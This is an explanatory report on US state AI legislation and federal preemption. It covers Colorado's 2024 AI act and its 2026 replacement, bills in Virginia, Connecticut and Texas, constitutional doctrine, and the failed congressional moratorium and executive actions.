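# Should US states pass comprehensive AI laws now or wait for federal action?

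## What a comprehensive AI law is and what can override it

A comprehensive AI law is a statute that sets duties for artificial intelligence across many sectors, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Several US states have tried to write one, but Congress has not. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws of any kind, and legislatures keep passing them. The White House and much of the technology industry want one national standard and want states to wait for it. Many state lawmakers and civil liberties groups reply that nobody knows when that standard will come or how much protection it will offer. Over the past year, the main attempts to override state laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*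 (2026). In January, a Democratic-controlled House will take over the issue.

Counts of state AI legislation vary depending on what they include. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, excluding 28 laws on data centers. The center counted 159 for all of 2025. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, puts the 2025 figure at 144, out of 1,208 bills. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in 2026.

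The bill totals are a poor guide to what companies have to do. Only about one bill in eight passed in 2025, and most of the AI laws states have enacted over the years either have little substance (study committees, school curriculum guidelines) or impose no requirements on companies that build or use AI, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) points out.

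### Three kinds of state law

The laws that do impose duties fall roughly into three groups. Comprehensive laws, like Colorado's 2024 act, govern AI that shapes important decisions about people. Targeted laws cover a single use of AI. Frontier laws cover the most capable general-purpose models and are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control more than unfair treatment of individuals.

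Most of the growth is in targeted laws. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, from eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Brennen also counts at least six new laws on health insurers' use of AI. California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

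Sources differ on whether comprehensive AI laws are expanding. Brennen sees a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026, while Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that omnibus statutes continued to expand. Both can be right, because the firm counts any cross-industry duty to tell consumers that AI is in use as omnibus. Such notice duties spread in 2026, but economy-wide duties to prevent discriminatory outcomes lost ground.

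Whether a state should act now or wait for Congress therefore depends on the kind of law. A legislature considering a chatbot law for children has little reason to wait, because the president's December 2025 executive order lists child safety among the subjects that federal preemption should not cover. Waiting makes the most sense for frontier laws, though a long wait could also do the most harm there. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so every state that regulates training regulates the same act, and a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, addresses this subject. Comprehensive laws fall in between. The FRONTIER Act would not change the rules for users of AI systems, so a state that delays a law on hiring or housing until that bill passes would be waiting for something the bill does not contain. The better argument for restraint on those subjects is that civil rights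 law already covers them.

### One landlord, one screening tool

The terms used in Colorado-style bills are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a landlord in Denver with two hundred apartments buys a tenant-screening tool from a software company in Texas. The tool scores each applicant using their credit file and court records, and the landlord rejects anyone who scores below a cutoff.

The Texas company that built the system is the developer, and the landlord who uses it on people is the deployer. A decision about access to housing is a consequential decision. Because the score determines or strongly influences that decision, the tool is a high-risk AI system, unlike the spell checker on the landlord's computer.

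Suppose the tool marks down anyone who has ever faced an eviction suit, even one the court threw out, and landlords in the area sue Black tenants more often. Black applicants with good records then lose apartments at a higher rate. If that unequal effect is unlawful, it is algorithmic discrimination, even if no one at either company intended it.

Comprehensive bills put duties on both the developer and the landlord because the developer doesn't know what cutoff score the landlord uses, and the landlord, who sees the applicants, can't see what went into the score. Colorado's 2024 act, which the state replaced before it took effect, therefore called for impact assessments and disclosure of foreseeable risks, according to The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*. Many small businesses overlook the duties of deployers such as the landlord. Epstein Becker Green warns clients that a company that only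 uses a vendor's tool is still responsible under most state frameworks.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption, and it can happen in several ways.

In express preemption, Congress says in the statute itself that it overrides state law. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, a current example, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A court applying such a clause mainly has to decide what its words cover.

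Federal law can override state law even without a clause that says so, which is called implied preemption. One form applies when state and federal law conflict. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, gives the example of a slaughterhouse with a pig that cannot walk, where federal law allows one way of handling the animal and state law requires another. It also cites national banks, which have certain powers under federal law that a state may not significantly hinder. A bank might be able to obey both governments, but the state rule would still defeat Congress's purpose.

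The other kind of implied preemption is field preemption. It applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress evidently meant to leave no room for state law, even state law that agrees with the federal rules. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, could quietly have this effect by making a federal center the hub for voluntary best practices in AI. That argument seems weak, because courts look for dense, binding federal rules before they find field preemption, and voluntary practices are nearly the opposite.

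A federal statute can also preempt state law to different degrees. Suppose Congress gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three. The state's deadline would survive if the federal rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, developers would have fifteen days everywhere. A moratorium goes further because it suspends state laws for a fixed period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-sponsor, called in November for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would stand. Someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective", which is easy for deadlines but much harder for a state law with tougher audits and weaker disclosure requirements.

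Finally, savings clauses list what a preemptive statute leaves alone. The FRONTIER Act's list includes generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and state procurement. In the Denver case, the landlord's duties would survive, but the software company's duty to disclose foreseeable risks might not if a court decided that the company was a "developer" under the bill and that the duty concerned risk transparency. The bill could therefore preempt part of a comprehensive law and leave the rest in force. In *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects such disputes over any statute that combines narrow preemption with tailored savings clauses.

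### What the president and the agencies can do without Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Unless it exercises a power that Congress has delegated, it cannot displace a state statute. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, as the December 2025 order did, but the department then has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids the state's rule. As an essay in the Harvard Law Review puts it, "Litigation authority, however, does not substitute for substantive lawmaking authority." Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) considers it far from certain that the order's approach will succeed. Lawsuits are also slow, and Jung, who favors a federal standard, notes that each one can reach only a single law.

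The federal government can also pressure states by threatening to withhold money, but this power has limits. *Artificial Authority* (2025), a law review article, argues that penalizing states this way by executive decision alone raises problems under the Spending Clause, which gives Congress control of federal spending.

A federal agency's rule overrides state law just as a statute would if Congress has given the agency power to issue binding rules on the subject and the agency stays within that power. An agency cannot give itself that power. In Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let the Federal Communications Commission override how states handled depreciation when setting local telephone rates, because Congress had left that matter to the states.

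The same difficulty is greater for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, as of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI. Congress has not enacted one since. An agency that wants to preempt state law must therefore find the power in an older statute. The Federal Trade Commission is trying to use its authority over deceptive practices, but so far it has only proposed a policy statement, which would explain how the agency interprets the law without binding states to that interpretation.

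### The dormant Commerce Clause

State AI laws can be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is a limit on the states that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce among the states.

The core of the dormant Commerce Clause is a rule against protectionism. A state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state competitors almost always fails. State AI laws look safe under this rule. Farlow's *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, a law student's survey published by Vanderbilt, finds no such favoritism in the major ones. California's frontier law, if anything, burdens companies headquartered in California most.

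Laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face a more lenient test, from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have required the company to build a packing plant for about $200,000 even though it already had one nearby in California. The Court struck down the order, holding that a neutral law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Challengers seldom win under this test. The article *Dormant Commerce Clause*, on state antitrust bills, finds that they have done best against rules for transportation and national sports leagues, where the problems with state-by-state regulation are easy to see, and worse against other economic and social laws.

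In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a state law's effects outside the state. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Nearly all of those pigs live elsewhere, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers did not claim discrimination. Relying on three older cases, they asked for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce beyond the state's borders. The Court refused, reading those cases as directed at protectionism, in particular at laws that tied prices in one state to prices in another.

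Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods* (2023) explains that Pike survived Ross because only three justices doubted that judges should weigh out-of-state costs against in-state benefits at all. Five justices also thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because one of the five, Justice Barrett, agreed that a court could not weigh the costs to farmers against a moral interest in the treatment of animals. The rule against controlling out-of-state prices also survived. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit relied on it to keep a Minnesota limit on generic drug prices on hold, a decision discussed in Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group.

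### The scholars' dispute

Kevin Frazier is among the legal scholars who think some state AI laws may not survive a constitutional challenge. His paper *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* traces the ban on legislating for other states to several parts of the Constitution, including the Import-Export Clause. The other sources matter because Ross dealt only with the dormant Commerce Clause. Arguments based on them are less tested, however, and a footnote in Frazier's House testimony cites Ruth Mason and Michael Knoll on scholars' doubts about the extraterritoriality doctrine.

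The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in AI companies, makes the Pike argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, which contends that recent state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their local benefits. In its strongest form, the argument is that a frontier model is a single national product, which a developer cannot train one way for New York and another for Texas. On this view, the model is more like a train crossing state lines than like pork. The benefit weighed against the costs is safety, which a court can at least try to measure, whereas Justice Barrett thought a moral objection to cruelty could not be weighed.

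Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh offer the most useful counterargument, although they write about state internet laws in general. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* they argue that such a law's validity should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in and follow that state's rules there. They read Ross as supporting them. On this view the Denver landlord's case is easy, because a screening tool has the apartment's address. A chatbot company can usually locate its users too. The only rules the argument doesn't cover are those on how a developer trains or tests a model, because a training run can't be divided by state.

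Defenders of frontier laws can also respond that California's pork rule governed how farmers in other states raised their animals, and the Supreme Court let it stand. A developer that complains of contradictory duties would have to identify specific contradictions, and the three existing frontier laws impose much the same requirements. Farlow warns that a patchwork of laws could halt AI development. That would be a strong Pike claim if a company could prove it, but he presents it as a risk, and his survey does not discuss Ross.

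Some of the challengers' allies seem to recognize this weakness. The International Center for Law & Economics urges the Justice Department to argue for a stronger dormant Commerce Clause in select cases, and the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a different doctrine, noting that Ross narrowed the old one. Under current law, a challenge to a tenant-screening rule looks weak, while a challenge to a rule about training frontier models has some merit but would be hard to win. The courts have given little guidance, and Colorado rewrote its act before any judge ruled on the merits of the suits against it.

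Congress could settle the constitutional question in the states' favor by consenting to state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily, but it would have to do so clearly. In New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire (1982), the Supreme Court held that a savings clause that merely left existing state authority in place did not amount to consent.

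## What happened to comprehensive bills in Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

The comprehensive bills of 2024 and 2025 looked alike because their sponsors had worked on them together. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, helped lead a bipartisan working group in which lawmakers from dozens of states compared drafts and tried to agree on definitions. Its members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican. They hoped to answer in advance the complaint that state laws would create a patchwork. If every state defined "deployer" and "consequential decision" the same way, a company could build one compliance program and use it everywhere. The plan required several states to pass much the same text, but Colorado was the only one that did.

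### Colorado's 2024 act, duty by duty

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) in May of that year, with a start date of February 1, 2026. It covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about Colorado residents in eight fields: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. This broad definition might have included a score that a manager glanced at and mostly ignored.

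The act's central duty was for developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the act's other requirements, and any rules the attorney general added, earned a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

Developers had to give deployers a summary of the system's training data, an account of its known limitations and how they had tested it for bias, and instructions for monitoring it. They also had to post a public statement about their high-risk systems. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

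Deployers had more duties. Each needed a risk management program that was reasonable given the company's size and a recognized standard, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each also had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards, and repeat it every year and within ninety days of a substantial modification. A deployer that discovered discrimination had to report it to the attorney general within ninety days.

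Deployers were to notify consumers before the decision. If the decision went against them, the deployer was to give them the main reasons, including how much the AI system contributed and where its data came from. Consumers could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions. The Denver landlord in the earlier example would probably have qualified, but would still have had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals.

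Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review while following a recognized risk framework.

### From signature to replacement

Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reports. In his letter to the legislature, which the law firm blog Health Law Advisor quotes, he described Colorado as "among the first in the country" to attempt regulation on such a scale. He also objected that the act regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, and said he would prefer a federal approach.

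In spring 2025 Rodriguez, the Senate sponsor of Colorado's AI act, introduced SB 25-318 to narrow it, but the bill died within days, and a late push to simply delay the act also failed. Lawmakers tried again in a special session that August but could not agree on a rewrite, so they passed SB25B-004, which moved the start date to June 30, 2026 and left the act largely intact (Werner, 2024, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, updated).

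On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to challenge the Colorado AI Act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the act compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause. The equal protection claim concerned the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argued that this exemption wrote discrimination into law. The exemption is narrower than that, since it covers widening a pool and does not mention choosing among the people in it, but it does treat some race-conscious uses of AI more favorably than others.

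The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department argued that deployers afraid of liability would adjust their systems to eliminate group disparities, even if no court had found those disparities unlawful. Colorado could answer that the act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. But companies have to act before a court decides which differences are unlawful, and a cautious company may make the adjustments the department described.

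No judge has ruled on these arguments. On April 27, at both sides' request, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from opening an investigation or bringing a case over any violation that occurs up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's future motion for a preliminary injunction. The order isn't limited to xAI and also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

That replacement, SB 26-189, came within three weeks. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) gives the signing date as May 14. Lawmakers had been working on revisions since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so the lawsuit did not start the rewrite, though it may have added pressure. This time, lawmakers had broad support from both parties.

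### What the new Colorado law dropped and kept

The 2026 law no longer requires companies to prevent discrimination in advance. Davis Polk (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk programs and impact assessments among the omissions. The law also drops the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining provisions mostly give people rights after a decision has gone against them.

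Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must actually affect the outcome. The 2024 act required only that the output could affect the outcome. The new bill also removes legal services from the list of covered fields.

Developers must still document a system's intended uses, training data categories and known limitations. Deployers must still give notice before a decision, though a prominent link or posting is enough. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information. People can still correct inaccurate data, and they can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That standard lets a company consider cost, while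 the old act's standard was technical feasibility.

However, the person conducting that review must have training, authority to override the decision and access to the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. The new act also has no general exemption for small companies, so a deployer with thirty employees has the same duties as a large company, though these are lighter than a large company's duties under the old act.

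A provision that has received less attention than the deletions covers discrimination suits under existing state law. It requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, and it generally voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct onto the other party. Software vendors can generally no longer use their standard terms to make customers pay all the damages.

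Only the attorney general can still enforce the law, and must usually give companies sixty days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that chance, and the provision granting it expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position. That is very little for a law covering every large employer, lender and insurer in the state, even with the exemptions many insurers and health care providers received.

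### Where the lawsuit and the rules stand

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the April order postpones its enforcement. Under that order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. If the state adopted them on December 15, xAI could wait until January 12 to file, and a ruling might take months. The attorney general could never pursue violations committed in the meantime. As of mid-November, xAI had not asked for an injunction, and the only docket entry since April concerned an attorney's withdrawal.

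xAI's suit will probably have to change because SB 26-189 repealed the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, the main targets of its equal protection claim. That claim also matters to the Justice Department, which the judge let intervene under a civil rights statute that covers equal protection cases. The objections to compelled disclosure and to burdens on interstate commerce could survive. But xAI may have trouble showing that the new law applies to its general-purpose chatbot, since the law excludes chatbots that are not marketed for consequential decisions and whose terms prohibit that use.

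The Colorado attorney general's office published a first draft of the rules in August, revised it on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The employment law firm Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the August draft created more work than the statutes suggested.

The sharpest dispute is over when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The October draft presumes that it does if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision matched it. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The objection is fair, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent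 review. Without some presumption, almost any company could claim that its manager had decided independently, and a rejected applicant would have no way to know whether that was true.

Crenshaw has a weaker case for asking the state to confirm that the law entirely excludes fixed cutoffs and if-then rules, because the statute covers technology that uses computation to produce scores and classifications, even if it doesn't learn or exercise discretion. The Chamber also wants a year to comply after the rules become final. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber points out that this offer doesn't bind future decisions. Consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

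### Virginia: a veto

Virginia came closest to enacting a law like Colorado's. Maldonado's HB 2094 would have imposed a similar duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, but it covered AI only where its output was the principal basis for a decision. It passed the Senate 21 to 19, matching the Democrats' majority there, and the House of Delegates by a similarly thin margin. Both votes were far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

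Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. He argued that its framework was too rigid to keep up with a fast-changing industry and would burden startups without large legal departments the most. He expected Virginia to lose jobs and investment under the bill. He also pointed to existing laws on discrimination, privacy and the use of data, and to his own executive order on AI in state government.

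Supporters of such bills have a good reply to the argument that existing law is enough. Discrimination law lets a rejected applicant sue, but it seldom requires a company to tell her that software scored her, and she is unlikely to challenge a score she doesn't know about. The argument about startups is harder to answer, because a small vendor selling to large employers would have needed much the same documentation as a large vendor, with fewer people to write it.

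### Connecticut: two failures, then a different bill

Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut, a Democrat, never had to veto a comprehensive bill because he made his opposition known before one reached him. Maroney's SB 2 passed the Senate in 2024, but House leaders did not call a vote after Lamont signaled that he would not sign it. Lamont worried that regulating early and largely alone would drive AI companies away from Connecticut, and he disliked the idea of each state writing its own rules. Maroney returned in 2025 with a trimmed version, which passed the Senate 32 to 4, but the House again did not vote on it. The wide Senate margin suggests that the bill had enough votes to pass but lacked the governor's support.

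In 2026 Lamont signed SB 5, which is still a broad law but covers multiple sectors through separate rules on subjects such as companion chatbots and automated employment decisions. It does not include a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the core of Maroney's 2024 bill.

### Texas: from foreseeable harm to intent

Capriglione's first draft of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, resembled Colorado's AI law. That bill, HB 1709, filed in December 2024, would have required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. After heavy criticism from business and conservative groups, he introduced a much shorter bill, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

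TRAIGA mostly prohibits conduct that few companies would admit to. It bars anyone from building or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, violate constitutional rights or produce child sexual abuse material. Government agencies may not use AI for social scoring and must tell people when they are dealing with AI. The attorney general enforces the law but must first give alleged violators sixty days to fix the problem. Companies can also test products in a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for a limited time.

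Under the Texas law's most important sentence for employers, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show an intent to discriminate. Colorado-style bills were largely meant to address unintended unequal effects, but Texas removed that part while keeping its bill's name.

### One employer, four laws

A hypothetical retailer with 400 employees receives 1,000 applications for warehouse jobs. A résumé-screening tool ranks them, and the retailer interviews the top 100 and rejects the rest. Nobody at the retailer knows that the tool marks down gaps in employment and so lowers the scores of many women who took time off to raise children.

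Under Colorado's 2024 act, the retailer would have had to assess the tool for discrimination risks before using it and every year afterward. A competent assessment might well have caught the problem. All 1,000 applicants would have received notice, and the 900 who were rejected would have received reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal. If the retailer had later discovered unlawful discrimination, it would have had ninety days to report it.

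The 2026 Colorado law doesn't require the retailer to look for the problem. A link on the application page can serve as notice. The retailer must then send the 900 rejected applicants an explanation within thirty days. The right to correct data does little for a woman with a career gap, because the gap on her résumé is accurate and the law doesn't let her demand that the score be corrected. Her best chance is to ask for human review, which the retailer must provide unless it can show that doing so would be commercially unreasonable. She could also sue under existing discrimination law, and the vendor might now share liability.

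Connecticut's SB 5 also works mainly through disclosure, so the retailer must tell applicants about the tool but has no general duty to test it for bias first. In Texas, TRAIGA doesn't require private employers to give notice or test the tool. The retailer would violate the act only if it intended to discriminate, which it did not. Federal employment discrimination law applies in all three states.

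### Why most of the 2025 bills failed

Vetoes explain only part of what happened. Virginia's bill was the only one vetoed. Connecticut's died before reaching the governor, and the first Texas draft was replaced by a milder bill from the same author. Governors clearly mattered, but that doesn't explain why a Republican governor in Virginia and Democratic governors in Connecticut and Colorado had similar doubts.

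Opponents cited cost more often than any other reason, and Colorado's experience offers some support for it. A bill that had been stuck for two years passed with votes from both parties once lawmakers removed the most expensive duties. But legislators in 2025 were reacting to predicted costs, which nobody had measured because no state had ever put such an act into force. Even in October 2026, Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of the much lighter replacement's cost.

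Vague definitions don't fully explain what happened to these bills. The complaint about them was justified, because "substantial factor" could cover so much. But Virginia's governor vetoed a bill with a tighter test, and Colorado's 2026 law passed with a definition that the state's attorney general is still trying to clarify.

The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. Business groups fought these bills in all four states, and the final texts moved in their direction. Companies may have won these changes through pressure, or by persuading governors who already worried about investment. The public record of votes and veto messages fits both explanations equally well.

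Fear of moving first fits the sequence of events best, and both Polis and Lamont voiced it. It also accounts for the weakness in the working group's plan, under which companies would get uniform rules only after several states had acted, and the first state would take on the risk with no benefit. Colorado went first, and within a year its governor and legislature were trying to change or delay the act. Any state that copied the 2024 text in 2025 would have adopted a law that Colorado was already trying to rewrite.

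## How Washington has tried to override state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans voted to make most state AI laws unenforceable for ten years, including Colorado's AI act, which the state's legislature failed to narrow or delay that same month. The attempt failed in the Senate. The president and members of both parties have since tried other approaches, but none has overridden a state statute.

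### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included the moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a broad bar on enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. Congress had clear authority to impose the moratorium through its power over interstate commerce. Colorado could not have enforced its AI act until 2035. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, writes that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing" (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

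Senate Republicans wanted to pass the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would have had trouble qualifying, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made it a condition of federal funding. Under his final version, a state that took money from a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. A state could keep its laws by refusing the money, but opponents argued that the wording also put at risk the $42 billion broadband program that states were already counting on.

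Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, held out for exemptions. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness. But the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could have raised that objection to almost any of them. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

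The vote count overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz and colleagues who had backed him voted to remove the provision once he had lost. The vote is good evidence that the moratorium lacked a majority, but it doesn't show how many senators would accept a federal law that replaced state rules with national ones.

### Why Republicans split

Republican supporters of preemption, including Cruz, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Representative Jay Obernolte of California, see AI as a national industry that state rules could slow down. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana warned in June 2026 that fifty different state laws would mean "falling behind China" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). Republican opponents of preemption distrust large technology companies, want to protect the authority of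 the states, or both. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said after the House vote that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill because it passed by one vote.

State officials made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May 2025, and 260 state legislators, from both parties and all fifty states, did the same in June. The most important letter was probably the one sent on June 27 by 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. They supported the rest of the president's budget bill and asked senators to remove only the moratorium. A Republican senator could therefore vote against it without seeming to side with Democrats.

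Blackburn supports a federal AI law and released her own 291-page draft in March 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive federal AI bill yet proposed. It would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and let people sue AI developers for harm. It would preserve generally applicable state law, and its child safety title would let states set stricter rules than Congress. Her dispute with Cruz is therefore largely about what should replace state rules, and it has continued. On September 30, 2026, Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. Democrats are also divided, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *Congress faces AI test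 as debate explodes over industry regulation*.

### The Action Plan and the defense bill

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House took up the funding idea in its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI money and avoid funding states with burdensome rules. The plan was a policy document and did not change any state's law.

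By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to attach it to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members are under pressure to accept provisions they dislike. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties sent a new letter of protest. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), but he said Republicans were looking for another place to put it.

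### Executive Order 14365

President Trump acted alone nine days later, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order relied on the executive branch's existing powers to sue, attach conditions to some grants and interpret statutes. Like any executive order, it could not directly cancel a state law.

On Trump's orders, the attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, but it has not yet won a judgment that a state AI law is invalid, the outcome that would matter to other states.

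Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to identify state AI laws it considered "onerous". The funding threat depended on that list, because states on it would lose access to any federal broadband grant money left after they had paid to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's preemption efforts mentioned neither a published list nor any state that had lost money, though that doesn't prove Commerce did nothing. Such a threat works mainly by making legislators worry about their own state, which is hard to do without a public list. In any case, states kept passing AI laws.

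### The White House framework and the FTC statement

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on March 20, 2026. This National Policy Framework, which Latham & Watkins describe as non-binding, asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the ground that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could not penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They would keep generally applicable laws, including those on fraud and child protection, and would still control where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI.

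The framework would almost certainly reach the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its effect on Colorado is less certain, because Congress or a court would have to decide when a duty to explain a rejected rental application becomes an undue burden. The framework also opposes any new federal body to write AI rules, so that work would fall to existing agencies and industry standards. Lawmakers in states with AI laws criticized the proposal, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) notes that the proposal put Washington in conflict with both Republican-led and Democratic-led states.

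On July 1, nearly four months after the order's deadline, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement's central claim, Broadband Breakfast reports, is that federal regulation overrides a state law such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict, even though Congress never said so.

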